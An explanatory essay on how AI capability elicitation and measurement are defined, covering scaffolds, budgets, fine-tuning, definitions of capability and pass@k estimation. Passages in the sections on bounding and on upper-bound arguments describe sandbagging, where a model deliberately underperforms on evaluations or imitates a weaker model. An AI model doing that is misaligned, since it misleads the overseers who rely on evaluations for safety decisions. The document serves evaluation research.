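# How capability elicitation is defined and how much effort capability measurements assume

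## What goes into a capability measurement

Capability elicitation is the work of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to show what it can do. It begins after a developer has finished training a model, and includes writing better instructions, giving the model software tools, letting it attempt a task several times, and training it a little further on examples of the task. The British government tests advanced models through its AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and cites research in which such methods improved models about as much as five to twenty times more computing during training would have.

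A model's test score depends partly on how hard somebody worked to get a good result, though people tend to read it as a fact about the model alone. This effort can have a large effect on the score, but reports often don't mention it. Evaluators use "capability" to mean what a system can do under stated conditions, and much of the dispute in the field is about which conditions to state.

### From the model to the claim

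*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) analyzes numerous published evaluations and lists their components. The trained model is the component people usually have in mind. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, contains billions of numerical settings called weights, which a developer adjusts during training on huge amounts of text. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Separate software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

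The prompt is the text that the model receives. To turn a task into a prompt, someone has to put the task into words, decide whether to include worked examples, and specify the form of the answer.

A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold, which many authors call a "harness", is the software that turns that text into action. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and puts the result into the next prompt. A model can take in a limited number of tokens at once, so on a long task the scaffold also has to drop or summarise earlier material, and the model loses access to anything dropped.

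Inference means running a trained model, and the inference budget is the tokens, time or money the evaluator allows for it. If the budget runs out, the task usually counts as a failure, even if the model was one step from the answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare a tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They found that larger token budgets substantially raised scores on several hard benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A low score may therefore result from the budget limit and be weak evidence of what the model can do.

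The task set is a sample of everything the evaluator wants to know about, and the scoring rule turns the model's outputs into a number. Even when a question has one right answer, a script first has to find the model's answer in its output, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that different scripts can give different scores to identical text. For open-ended questions, a human expert or a second model marks the answer against a list of what it should contain. Small settings also affect the score. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, goes through the choices that arise at each stage. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that in Epoch's tests, the same model's results ranged from 74 to 80 percent depending on the configuration.

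People must then judge what the score implies about risk or usefulness. Testing directly whether a model can help cause a mass-casualty attack would itself be dangerous, so evaluators use stand-in tasks and argue that success on them tracks the dangerous ability. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, and describes checking them against human experts and against studies of what people achieve with and without the model. Tests of useful abilities can also differ from the work they are meant to represent. Carro and colleagues relay a complaint that models are scored on professional exams even though lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

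### One model, four set-ups

Suppose a company has trained a language model, Model M, and wants to know whether it can find security flaws. The company's evaluators write 160 small programs and plant one flaw in each. For each program, the model must supply an input that makes the program crash. A script runs the program on that input, and the model gets a point if it crashes. The evaluators use 60 of the programs for trying things out and keep the other 100 for the final scores. Every number in this example is invented.

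| Set-up | What the evaluators do | Programs crashed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Show the program and ask for an input that crashes it | 18 |
| Step-by-step prompt | Ask the model to trace how data moves through the program, name the weak line, and only then write the input | 31 |
| Scaffold with tools | Let the model run the program, read the error messages and revise its input, with a much larger token budget | 57 |
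| Fine-tuned version | Train the model further on worked solutions to the 60 spare programs, then run it in the same scaffold | 72 |

In fine-tuning, shown in the last row, the evaluators train a finished model further, adjusting its weights using a chosen set of examples or rewards. The weights are the same in all the earlier rows, so the rise from 18 to 57 happened without any change to the model. It is hard to tell how much of that rise came from the tools, because the scaffold run also had a larger token budget. To separate the two effects, the evaluators would have to run the step-by-step prompt and the scaffold with the same number of tokens.

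The score also depends on which tasks were sampled. With 100 tasks and a success rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/100), or about 5 percentage points for 57 successes. A different hundred programs of the same kind could easily have produced a score of 50 or 64.

There is a case for treating each of the four numbers as Model M's capability. A casual user would see roughly 18, a competent engineer could reach 57 without changing the weights, and someone who can retrain the model could get 72. A sceptic may object that the fine-tuning behind the 72 taught Model M something it could not do before. Nor is 72 necessarily the maximum, since another team with another month might reach 80.

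Real scores vary just as widely. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

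Readers who do not know about the two harnesses can badly misread the scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness. Two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had claimed that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's scores. This is a developer's account of its own model, but if it is roughly right, a good part of the apparent leap between the two models came from a change in the software around them.

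Programming tests show a similar spread. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software repair benchmark in one scaffold and 55.4% in another. Six leading models tested in a single scaffold differed by only 4.9 points. These figures come from a public leaderboard, not from the paper's own tests.

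One response is to decide in advance what is being measured. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends that evaluators who care about the model test it in several scaffolds and report how much their conclusions change. If they care about a product that customers will use as it stands, the scaffold is part of what they are measuring. The glossary in *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, already distinguishes the two. It uses "AI model" for the program that turns inputs into outputs and "AI system" for the model together with the system's other components.

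### Ability, performance and tendency

Evaluators have borrowed a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the skill someone has, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. An art appraiser who can spot forgeries may miss one because her phone keeps ringing, but she still has the skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from tests of whether a model can follow what another person falsely believes. A model that has not been trained to answer questions may fail to reply in the required format, yet assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the test story than to the wrong one.

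A high score can also be misleading. An appraiser who has seen the list of forgeries beforehand will get a perfect score without any skill. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) observes that researchers studying language models have mostly guarded against this error, and have been quicker to doubt good results than bad ones. Experimenters in psychology worry both that a good result may overstate ability and that a bad one may understate it.

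*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours workers of a certain age or gender. The system finds the best assignment whenever age and gender are absent, so bias is the reason its other assignments are worse than they should be.

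The two also behave differently in the mathematics. A standard model from educational testing gives the probability of success on a task as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a how sharply success depends on the difference. When ability equals difficulty the probability is one half, and more ability always helps. More of a propensity may not. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply this rising curve by a falling one, and rescale the result, to get a hump with a best range in the middle. Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless system and an overcautious one both choose badly, however well they can multiply.

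Refusal is the most awkward propensity for capability tests. Companies train their models to decline harmful requests, and crashing other people's programs may look like one. Suppose the release version of Model M declines 40 of the 100 test programs, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. If each refusal counts as a failure, the scaffold score falls from 57 to about 34, although the model's skill has not changed. Evaluators therefore ask for a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. The AI Security Institute wants access to both this model and the release version, and wants to be able to switch safeguards off and fine-tune. Evaluators can use the helpful-only version to measure what a person could get out of the model if the refusals failed, and the release version to test how well the refusals hold up.

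The 60 spare programs in the example form the development set, on which evaluators may try out prompts, repair the scaffold and fine-tune as much as they like. The other 100 are the test set, which they use only for the final score. Had they trained Model M on worked solutions to the test programs, it might have scored 95 by reproducing answers it had already seen. This happens in practice. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one of the official scaffolds for τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, loaded worked examples that overlapped with test tasks in the airline section.

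### Understating and overstating

Suppose the company has a rule that it must add safeguards before release if Model M crashes 50 or more of the 100 programs. The company could sell the model as it is if it tested with the plain question or the step-by-step prompt, but not if it used the scaffold or the fine-tuned version. Song and colleagues describe real development and deployment decisions that similarly depend on whether a risk assessment crosses a threshold. The rules that attach consequences to scores differ a good deal between companies and governments.

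An evaluator who stops at 31 has understated what the model can do. If the company releases the model and a customer spends two weeks building a scaffold, the customer will have a tool that crashes 57 programs in 100. Infrastructure errors can also make a model look less capable than it is. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, as many as 6% of the tasks failed because of errors in the computing infrastructure, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

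McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models made better use of large token budgets, so a test that keeps its old token limit can understate the capability of each new generation by more than the last. A chart of those scores would then show slower progress than actually occurred.

The AI Security Institute wrote in the same account of its early lessons that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get near the best performance a well-motivated user could elicit from a model.

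Overstating a capability also does harm. If the company reports the 95 from leaked test programs, it may needlessly withhold or restrict a useful product. Or a customer may buy the product to check code for flaws and find that it misses most of them. Evaluators can also overstate a capability without leaked answers, for instance by trying thirty prompts on the test set and reporting only the highest score, which is partly luck. A single score can contain both errors if a team lets test tasks slip into its training examples and also cuts the runs short. The score may then be close to correct, but it would still be a poor guide to what the model does on a new program with more time.

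## How capability and elicitation are defined

Model M, the invented model from the security test, crashed 18, 31, 57 or 72 of the 100 programs depending on how the evaluators set it up. Whether these are four measurements of one ability depends on what "can" means in a sentence like "Model M can find security flaws", which evaluators rarely explain. Some who have tried to define it mean an ability that stays the same whatever the set-up, while others mean the result a particular kind of user could get.

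The most detailed attempt to define capability comes from philosophy. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, take a long debate about what it is for a person to be able to do something and adapt it to language models. They reject a definition that they think most researchers hold without stating it, and offer a replacement.

### What a definition has to get right

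To check whether a model can do something, an evaluator first has to decide what counts as an occasion for doing it and what counts as success. In Model M's test, each program with a planted flaw is an occasion, and a crash is a success. Harding and Sharadin call the occasion a query and distinguish it from the prompt. For addition, the numbers 23 and 34 form a query, and "What is 23 + 34?" is one of many possible prompts for it. They count the rule for turning queries into prompts among the "background conditions", along with the tools, the token budget and the method of picking each token.

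Harding and Sharadin derive three requirements from the flaws in the crudest test of whether a model has an ability. That test would give the model one query under one set of background conditions, and would treat success as showing that the model has the ability and failure as showing that it lacks it.

A definition of capability should include reliability. Given enough attempts, a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random will produce any text, including a correct proof, so in a sense it "can" do anything. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10^47. Crediting such a program with abilities is uninformative, so a definition should require success across a range of queries. The reliability required depends on the ability. If the question is whether a model can produce hate speech, a single case may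 be enough to cause concern.

A definition should also respect the distinction between competence and performance. On one set of abstract puzzles, researchers raised models' scores just by changing how the software splits text into tokens. Harding and Sharadin's intuition is that such changes affect how the ability is drawn out but leave the ability itself the same. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies the distinction to evidence, holding that a failure shows that a model lacks a capacity only if there is no equally good explanation on which the model has it.

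Finally, the success must not be a coincidence. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, its performance dropped. OpenAI's GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset of causes and effects, so its good answers on that dataset were poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

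The boundary between a shortcut and an ability is hard to define. *Representation in large language models* (2025) returns to BERT and considers the possibility that the model's internal information about shared words really did drive its good performance. Harding and Sharadin allow that a shortcut would amount to the ability if it worked in every case. In their view, a success is coincidental only if the shortcut and the real skill would give different answers in some possible cases, which an evaluator can then look for.

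### The orthodox analysis and the answer 57

Here is the definition that Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning researchers work with:

*A model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X.*

The orthodox analysis gets its name because it follows a standard philosophical account of the word "can". It requires reliability, and it accounts well for the difference between competence and performance, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. Once Model M has scored 57, its score of 18 with a plain question is only weak evidence against its capability.

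In their counterexample, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it has not added the numbers. In a variant, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 before posing the same sum, and the model happens to give 57.

These cases alone are less of a problem for the definition than they seem, because it requires success over many queries. A fixed answer of 57 is wrong when the sum is 23 + 35, and a random whole number from 50 to 60 is right at most one time in eleven. But the problem returns if the evaluator can choose any rule for writing prompts, because the definition doesn't exclude a rule that calculates each sum and puts the answer in the prompt. For 23 + 35, the prompt would include an instruction to output 58. A model that can only copy would then get every sum right and qualify as able to add.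 Harding and Sharadin call such background conditions gerrymandered.

This could happen by accident when people test models with tools. Suppose the scaffold in Model M's test included an automatic program that bombards software with inputs until it crashes. Model M might score 90 just by starting that program. The company would have good reason to care about the score, but the program would have found the flaws, not Model M.

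### What "trying" means for a language model

Harding and Sharadin's replacement draws on an idea that goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century: a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. Their version for models, the conditional analysis, runs as follows:

*A model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across queries, it succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing X.*

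Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as a label for a kind of explanation, without assuming that a language model actually tries to do anything. They judge the explanation by whether it predicts what the model would do in changed circumstances. Under their test, the output should change when the evaluator alters the input in a way that matters for the task, and stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter.

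A model answers 57 to the plain question "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, it will answer 58 when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, and it will still answer 57 when she asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57, replacing 23 with 24 leaves the answer at 57, so the model fails the first part of the test. If the instruction is instead to give a random number, writing "plus" for the plus sign will probably change the answer, so the model fails the second part. The evaluator can also test directly whether the model is repeating a number, by changing the 57 in the first instruction to 61 and checking whether the model answers 61.

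A model can try in this sense and still fail. For example, a model that answered 56 to every wording of 23 + 34, and 57 to every wording of 24 + 34, would be trying to add, even though both answers are one too low.

The definition leads to a procedure. The evaluator generates many queries and runs each of them under several sets of background conditions. With a test that she has fixed in advance, she throws away every output that is not directed at the task. If there is a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on what remains, it has the ability. For any one set of conditions,

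P(tries and succeeds) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that it tries)

and the ability depends on the last factor. This separates the effects of different techniques. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task, while step-by-step reasoning raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. They think that training a model on human ratings, which companies use to discourage harmful answers, mostly makes it try less often. The release version of Model M declined 40 programs and crashed about 34, so it succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts. That is the same 57% as the version that never declines.

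The success rate is unreliable when a model makes few attempts. If Model M had attempted only the ten easiest programs and crashed them all, its success rate would be 100%. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model makes attempts on only a narrow range of queries, so an evaluator who uses their analysis should report the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

The test is also unusually easy to apply to sums. If the task is to find an input that crashes a program, many different answers can be correct, and a model that samples its tokens may give a different one each time. "The same output" would then have to mean something like "an input that triggers the same flaw". Harding and Sharadin concede that in translation any change to the text may matter, which leaves nothing to hold constant. A test of behaviour also cannot separate two abilities that always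 produce the same outputs. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest looking at the computations inside the model.

Philosophers' standard objection to conditional definitions is that some people would succeed if they tried but are unable to try. Harding and Sharadin construct a version for models. If training were so thorough that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech, the model would seem to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They mention a revised definition, which requires that some action be practically available to the model and that trying this action would typically result in doing X. Availability would depend on how probable the model makes the texts that carry out the action. Philosophers dispute whether this revision works even for people. The problem is less pressing for evaluators as long as determined users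 keep finding prompts that get past the training.

### Where the model ends, and how to compare two of them

All of this assumes a clear distinction between the model and its background conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and treat everything else as background, even the software that splits text into tokens.

They regard this as a convention and suggest that it makes sense to treat a feature of the scaffold as part of the model if it stays fixed across all evaluations of that model. When a scaffold links many model calls in complicated ways, they would call the combination a new model, and they count a fine-tuned model as new too. On this account, the 57 belongs to Model M and the 72 to a different but closely related model. They add, however, that if very little training is enough to produce an ability, this is indirect evidence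 that the original model had it.

Different teams can therefore draw the line between a system and its operational context in different places. A company that sells one product holds its scaffold fixed in every test, while an outside laboratory might run the same weights in six scaffolds. The two may then publish conflicting claims about "the model" without disagreeing about any fact. Carro and colleagues, who build on Harding and Sharadin's distinction, ask evaluators to describe both the system and its context. A report should identify the system by its architecture, version and any fine-tuning, and separately record its operational context, including the form of access, settings, tools and inference budget.

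The distinction also applies to safeguards. Suppose a company puts a filter between a model and its users that catches every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability and lacks only the ability to produce the harmful output in that deployment. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap. A person who cannot break that vase still has the general ability to break vases. Conversely, an appraiser who has memorised every vase his employer handles can do his job there without being able to detect forgeries elsewhere.

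Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best and comparing those results, leaving out any conditions in which a model is not trying. HELM, a large benchmarking project from 2022, deliberately gave every model the same prompt. Harding and Sharadin object that identical conditions may hamper one model more than another. Comparisons with people have the same weakness. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get the question without any preparation.

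The choice of prompt can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose Model A scores 60 with one prompt and 40 with another, while Model B scores 45 and 65. A leads by 15 points with the first prompt, and B leads by 25 with the second. If each model is scored with its better prompt, B leads by 5.

But this recommendation depends on how much effort the evaluators put into finding good prompts. If they had never thought of the second prompt, A would have won. A developer could spend months on prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, and honestly report the best conditions it had found for each. The definition requires only that suitable conditions exist, and it puts no limit on the skill or time needed to find them. HELM fixes the prompts because it treats prompting as something users do. Harding and Sharadin reply that what a model can do and what its users can do with it are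 separate questions. They leave the second question to other work, but many safety decisions depend on what users can do.

### Capability relative to somebody's effort

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines capability elicitation as finding the score that represents the full capabilities likely to be accessible with a certain amount of enhancement after training. Enhancement covers fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation when the model runs, and the amount should be comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out. Other evaluators refer to a "plausible" or "moderate" amount of effort without naming a particular actor. An evaluator who adopts such a definition can estimate what further work would achieve instead of doing all of it.

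Elicitation techniques improve after a model is released, and the Google DeepMind paper warns that a new technique may reveal that the model was released without sufficient safeguards. The paper also cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as saying that active elicitation guards against a model that someone has adjusted to fail an evaluation while keeping the ability it tests.

The paper acknowledges that its definition sets no stopping point, because there will always be some further way to improve a model's result. Evaluators could put in more effort than any attacker would, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. It leaves open how much elicitation is appropriate.

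This approach treats a capability as a relation between effort and score. The score that people can get from Model M depends on their effort, but the weights may still fix how the score changes with effort. Similarly, the amount of sugar that dissolves in a litre of water depends on the temperature, but the curve relating amount to temperature is a fixed property of sugar and water. This may reconcile two views that seem to conflict. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that capability is "elicited, not intrinsic", while Harding and Sharadin hold that the ability stays the same as the methods vary. If the score does depend on effort in this way, reporting it without the effort is like reporting a solubility without the temperature. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that a capability claim without its elicitation methods is a claim about a testing configuration.

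Stating how much effort a measurement assumes does not rule out coincidental success, because a bad actor can also paste an answer into a prompt and have the model repeat it. This gives the bad actor nothing new, so evaluators of misuse have their own reason to adopt Harding and Sharadin's third requirement.

Some recent definitions tie capability to the conditions of measurement, which avoids the question of effort. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. Failing a single item does not count as lacking the capability, because ambiguous wording or a script that misreads the answer could explain the failure. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) defines a capability as a named behaviour that evaluators can observe in at least one application and measure at a stated level of evidence.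 Evaluators with no firm way to check an answer should report the capability as unverified.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build on work that estimates a model's ability against the difficulty of tasks, which makes it possible to predict the model's success on tasks outside the original benchmark. All three approaches are useful to someone who will run the model much as the evaluators did. They cannot measure what a more determined user would get from it, because even an estimate of ability comes from runs in a particular set-up.

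### Bounding what happens after release

A more demanding definition starts from the decision the evaluation has to support. Under it, a capability evaluation sets an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Evaluators choose the measure of risk, build proxy tasks, establish an upper bound on the model's performance on those tasks, and extrapolate to the risk itself. Elicitation is the procedure that establishes the upper bound on task performance.

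A model may perform better after release than it did in testing for two reasons, and each calls for its own kind of elicitation. First, people may get more out of the model than the evaluators did, by building a better scaffold or fine-tuning it. *Human-bounding elicitation* puts an upper bound on what they could achieve. Second, the model may behave differently in use because something in its new situation brings out performance that the test did not. For example, it may have sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on the evaluation. *Generalisation-bounding elicitation* puts an upper bound on what the model could do after such a change.

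Evaluators use prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for both purposes, and one experiment may serve both, but each purpose needs a different argument. On the human side, evaluators have to argue that their own team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for. Even if it is, the model might hold back from both groups, so evaluators also have to argue that their methods would have removed whatever was holding it back.

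Both arguments are easier to make for a deployment that stays the same. After a company publishes a model's weights, the whole research community can work on it for years, and no team can replicate all of that work. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the evaluation as techniques improve.

This definition of elicitation is odd because it counts only successful attempts. Suppose evaluators reported 57 as their ceiling for Model M and a customer later reached 65. By this definition, the evaluators never elicited the capability, however skilled their work. A company deciding on safeguards does need a number that nobody will exceed, but evaluators also need a word for what they do when they can't yet know whether the ceiling will hold.

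The AI Security Institute's protocol defines elicitation experiments as designed to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities after training. Unlocking an ability means removing an obstacle to something the model can already do, for example with a prompt that makes clear which question it should answer. Techniques that enhance an ability add something, and the institute's list includes internet access, a command line, and several copies of the model criticising each other's work. The word "latent" fits only the abilities that are unlocked. In the scaffold run, Model M could read error messages it couldn't see before, so it is hard to describe the whole rise to 57 as the release of something it already had.

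The difference hardly matters for an estimate of misuse, since a criminal benefits equally from either. It matters more for other uses of the same experiments. The institute hopes to use elicitation to forecast future models with few resources. This relies on enhancement, because today's model with a lot of help stands in for a later model with less. Someone who suspects a model of hiding an ability, however, needs to know that the experiment only unlocked it, because a high score is not evidence of hiding if the experiment could have taught the model the skill.

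### A common notation

A little notation makes these definitions easier to compare. Let E be the set of elicitation methods that fall within some stated effort. Each method e is a complete recipe, with its prompts, tools, token budget and any fine-tuning. Let S(e) be the expected score with that recipe, averaged over the kind of task in question and over the randomness in the model's outputs. The capability relative to E is the highest of these expected scores:

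C(E) = max S(e), over all e in E

Adding methods to E can raise this number but not lower it. The definitions differ mainly in which methods they include in E and which successes they count.

| Definition | What belongs in E | What counts as success | What it implies for Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox analysis | Every possible set of background conditions | Any reliable success | At least 57, with no limit on how clever the set-up may be |
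| Conditional analysis | The same | Success when the output is directed at the task | At least 57, if the scaffold does not do the work for it |
| Effort-indexed definition | What a named actor could plausibly do | Any success within that effort | At least 57 for a competent engineer, at least 72 for someone who can retrain the model |
| Bounding definition | Whatever could happen in the deployment, including changes in the model's behaviour | A ceiling that holds | No figure without a further argument |
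| Definition tied to one measurement | A single set-up | Any success in that set-up | 18, 31, 57 or 72, each for its own set-up |

If evaluators try some of the methods in E, the best expected score among those methods cannot be higher than C(E), the best across the whole set. Their experiment therefore gives a lower bound on C(E), and running it more carefully cannot make the result an upper bound.

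The observed score only estimates the lower bound, because evaluators test 100 programs and S(e) is an average over all programs of that kind. With a standard error of about 5 points, a score of 57 supports the claim that Model M's expected score in that set-up is at least 49, with roughly 95% confidence. Choosing the best of many results also biases the estimate upward. If thirty prompts all had a true success rate of 50% and their errors were independent, the highest of the thirty observed scores would average about 60, which is why evaluators should choose the prompt on the development set. The method must also belong to E, so the 72 from the fine-tuned version is not a lower bound for customers who cannot retrain the model.

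The elicitation gap is the difference between C(E) and the score the evaluators measured. If Model M's evaluators had stopped at 31, and their rule concerned users able to build a scaffold, the gap would have been at least 26 points. This is a minimum because C(E) is unknown and someone may yet score above 57. *Frontier Lag* describes a related gap in academic papers, which may reflect weaker elicitation than the models allow. It suggests that slow publication, limited access to models and reporting habits may all affect the size of that gap.

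The term "upper bound" can be misleading in this literature. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) contrasts average performance with "upper-bound elicitation", which looks for the most that an AI system can achieve in favourable conditions. The paper argues that a few closely watched attempts are enough for this, and that evaluators may intervene to get past refusals, CAPTCHAs, and crashed infrastructure. Such attempts still establish a lower bound on C(E), because they show that the system can achieve at least that much.

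### Arguing for an upper bound

Testing alone can give a true upper bound when E is small enough to test completely. For example, some customer-service systems let users pick only from a fixed menu of questions. An evaluator can run every question on the menu, and the highest score is then C(E), apart from sampling error.

When E is too large for that, evaluators can use a method stronger than any in E. If they have good reason to think that fine-tuning on worked solutions beats any prompt or scaffold a customer could devise, they can treat the 72 as a ceiling for customers, give or take sampling error. The experiment that produced the 72 does not establish that fine-tuning is stronger, so that claim needs separate evidence. Evaluators may also add a safety margin to allow for elicitation they did not carry out, but its size needs its own justification.

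A failed search is also evidence about what a model can do. Suppose that before any testing there is an even chance that some method in E would take Model M to 80 or more, and that a good team has a 70% chance of finding such a method if it exists. If the team finds none, the probability that one exists falls from 50% to about 23%. If a hurried team with a 10% chance of finding it had failed instead, the probability would fall only to about 47%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a failed search is stronger evidence when more effort went into it. If a model can sandbag against the team's methods, the team is less likely to find the ability, so its failure to do so is weaker evidence that the ability is absent.

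*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) offers a more general argument for the same asymmetry. It assumes that a system's output can depend on its input only through what the system perceives of it. A system that cannot tell two inputs apart must then treat them alike, and an evaluator who expected different answers will notice that both inputs get the same one. A system that can tell them apart can still answer as if it could not. More capable systems can therefore imitate less capable ones, but not the reverse. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to approximately reproduce a weaker model's capability profile. The argument does not show how often models do this without such training, which has to be tested by experiment.

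One proposal is to report both a lower and an upper bound on a model's capabilities. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) represents these capabilities as a region in space. Elicitation enlarges the inner part that tests have demonstrated, and the distance from there to an outer boundary measures how much remains untested. The outer boundary is only as reliable as the paper's mathematical assumptions. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* proposes a smaller step that developers could take now, which is to publish each capability result as a lower bound, together with the elicitation conditions, so that others can see what nobody tested.

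## Computing budgets, repeated attempts and agent software

Evaluators who report a lower bound should state, among other conditions, how much they spent on longer attempts, more attempts and the scaffold when they ran the model.

Evaluators limit computing use in different units. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems that gives each model four runs per problem and a million output tokens per run. For a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch AI set the limit in dollars and hours. Other evaluators limit the number of turns, where a turn is one round of the model acting and the scaffold responding.

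These units are hard to convert into one another. To put published limits on one scale, McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate some of the conversions from their own runs. They found that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, used about 16 million tokens, and 3.3 hours on Terminal-Bench used about 7.3 million. These figures would have been different with another scaffold or a faster server, and the amount of work a dollar limit covers changes whenever a company changes its prices.

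### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The software that runs a language model usually picks tokens partly at random, so a model may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Suppose it solves a particular task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

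pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a whole benchmark, evaluators work this out for each task and average the results. Here are two invented models with the same score on a single attempt:

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5% on every task | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| p = 10% on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |

With a hundred attempts per task, the first model solves nearly every task. The second solves no more than half, because extra attempts don't help on tasks it has no chance of solving.

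An evaluator therefore can't calculate pass@k from a published single-attempt score. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply and then flattens, so putting the average p into the formula gives the highest pass@k compatible with that average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives three sample problems that the model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Putting their average, 36%, into the formula gives a pass@10 of 99%. Calculating pass@10 separately for each problem gives about 100%, 84% and 5%, which average 63%.

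Evaluators never know p exactly. They could make k attempts at each task and record whether any succeeded, but the result would vary a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counted the successes, c. (They used 200 attempts per problem, for values of k up to 100.) Their estimate for each problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The denominator counts all the groups of k attempts that one could draw from the n. The numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. The estimate is thus the share of groups with at least one success, and it is unbiased because any k of the n independent attempts are a fair sample of what k attempts would produce.

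Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a task and succeeds twice, and the evaluator wants pass@5. The 10 attempts can form 252 groups of five, of which 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula gives only 67%. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased. Its result is too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

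*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimator requires n independent draws from the model for the same prompt, with n reasonably large compared with k. The paper criticises evaluators who use n for the number of test cases run on a single submission, since a program checked with twenty tests is still only one attempt. Attempts are not independent if the model can read its earlier ones.

The estimator cannot be used for any k larger than n. If a model has a 0.3% chance of solving a task, 100 attempts will all fail about three times in four, giving an estimate of zero. But someone who makes 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

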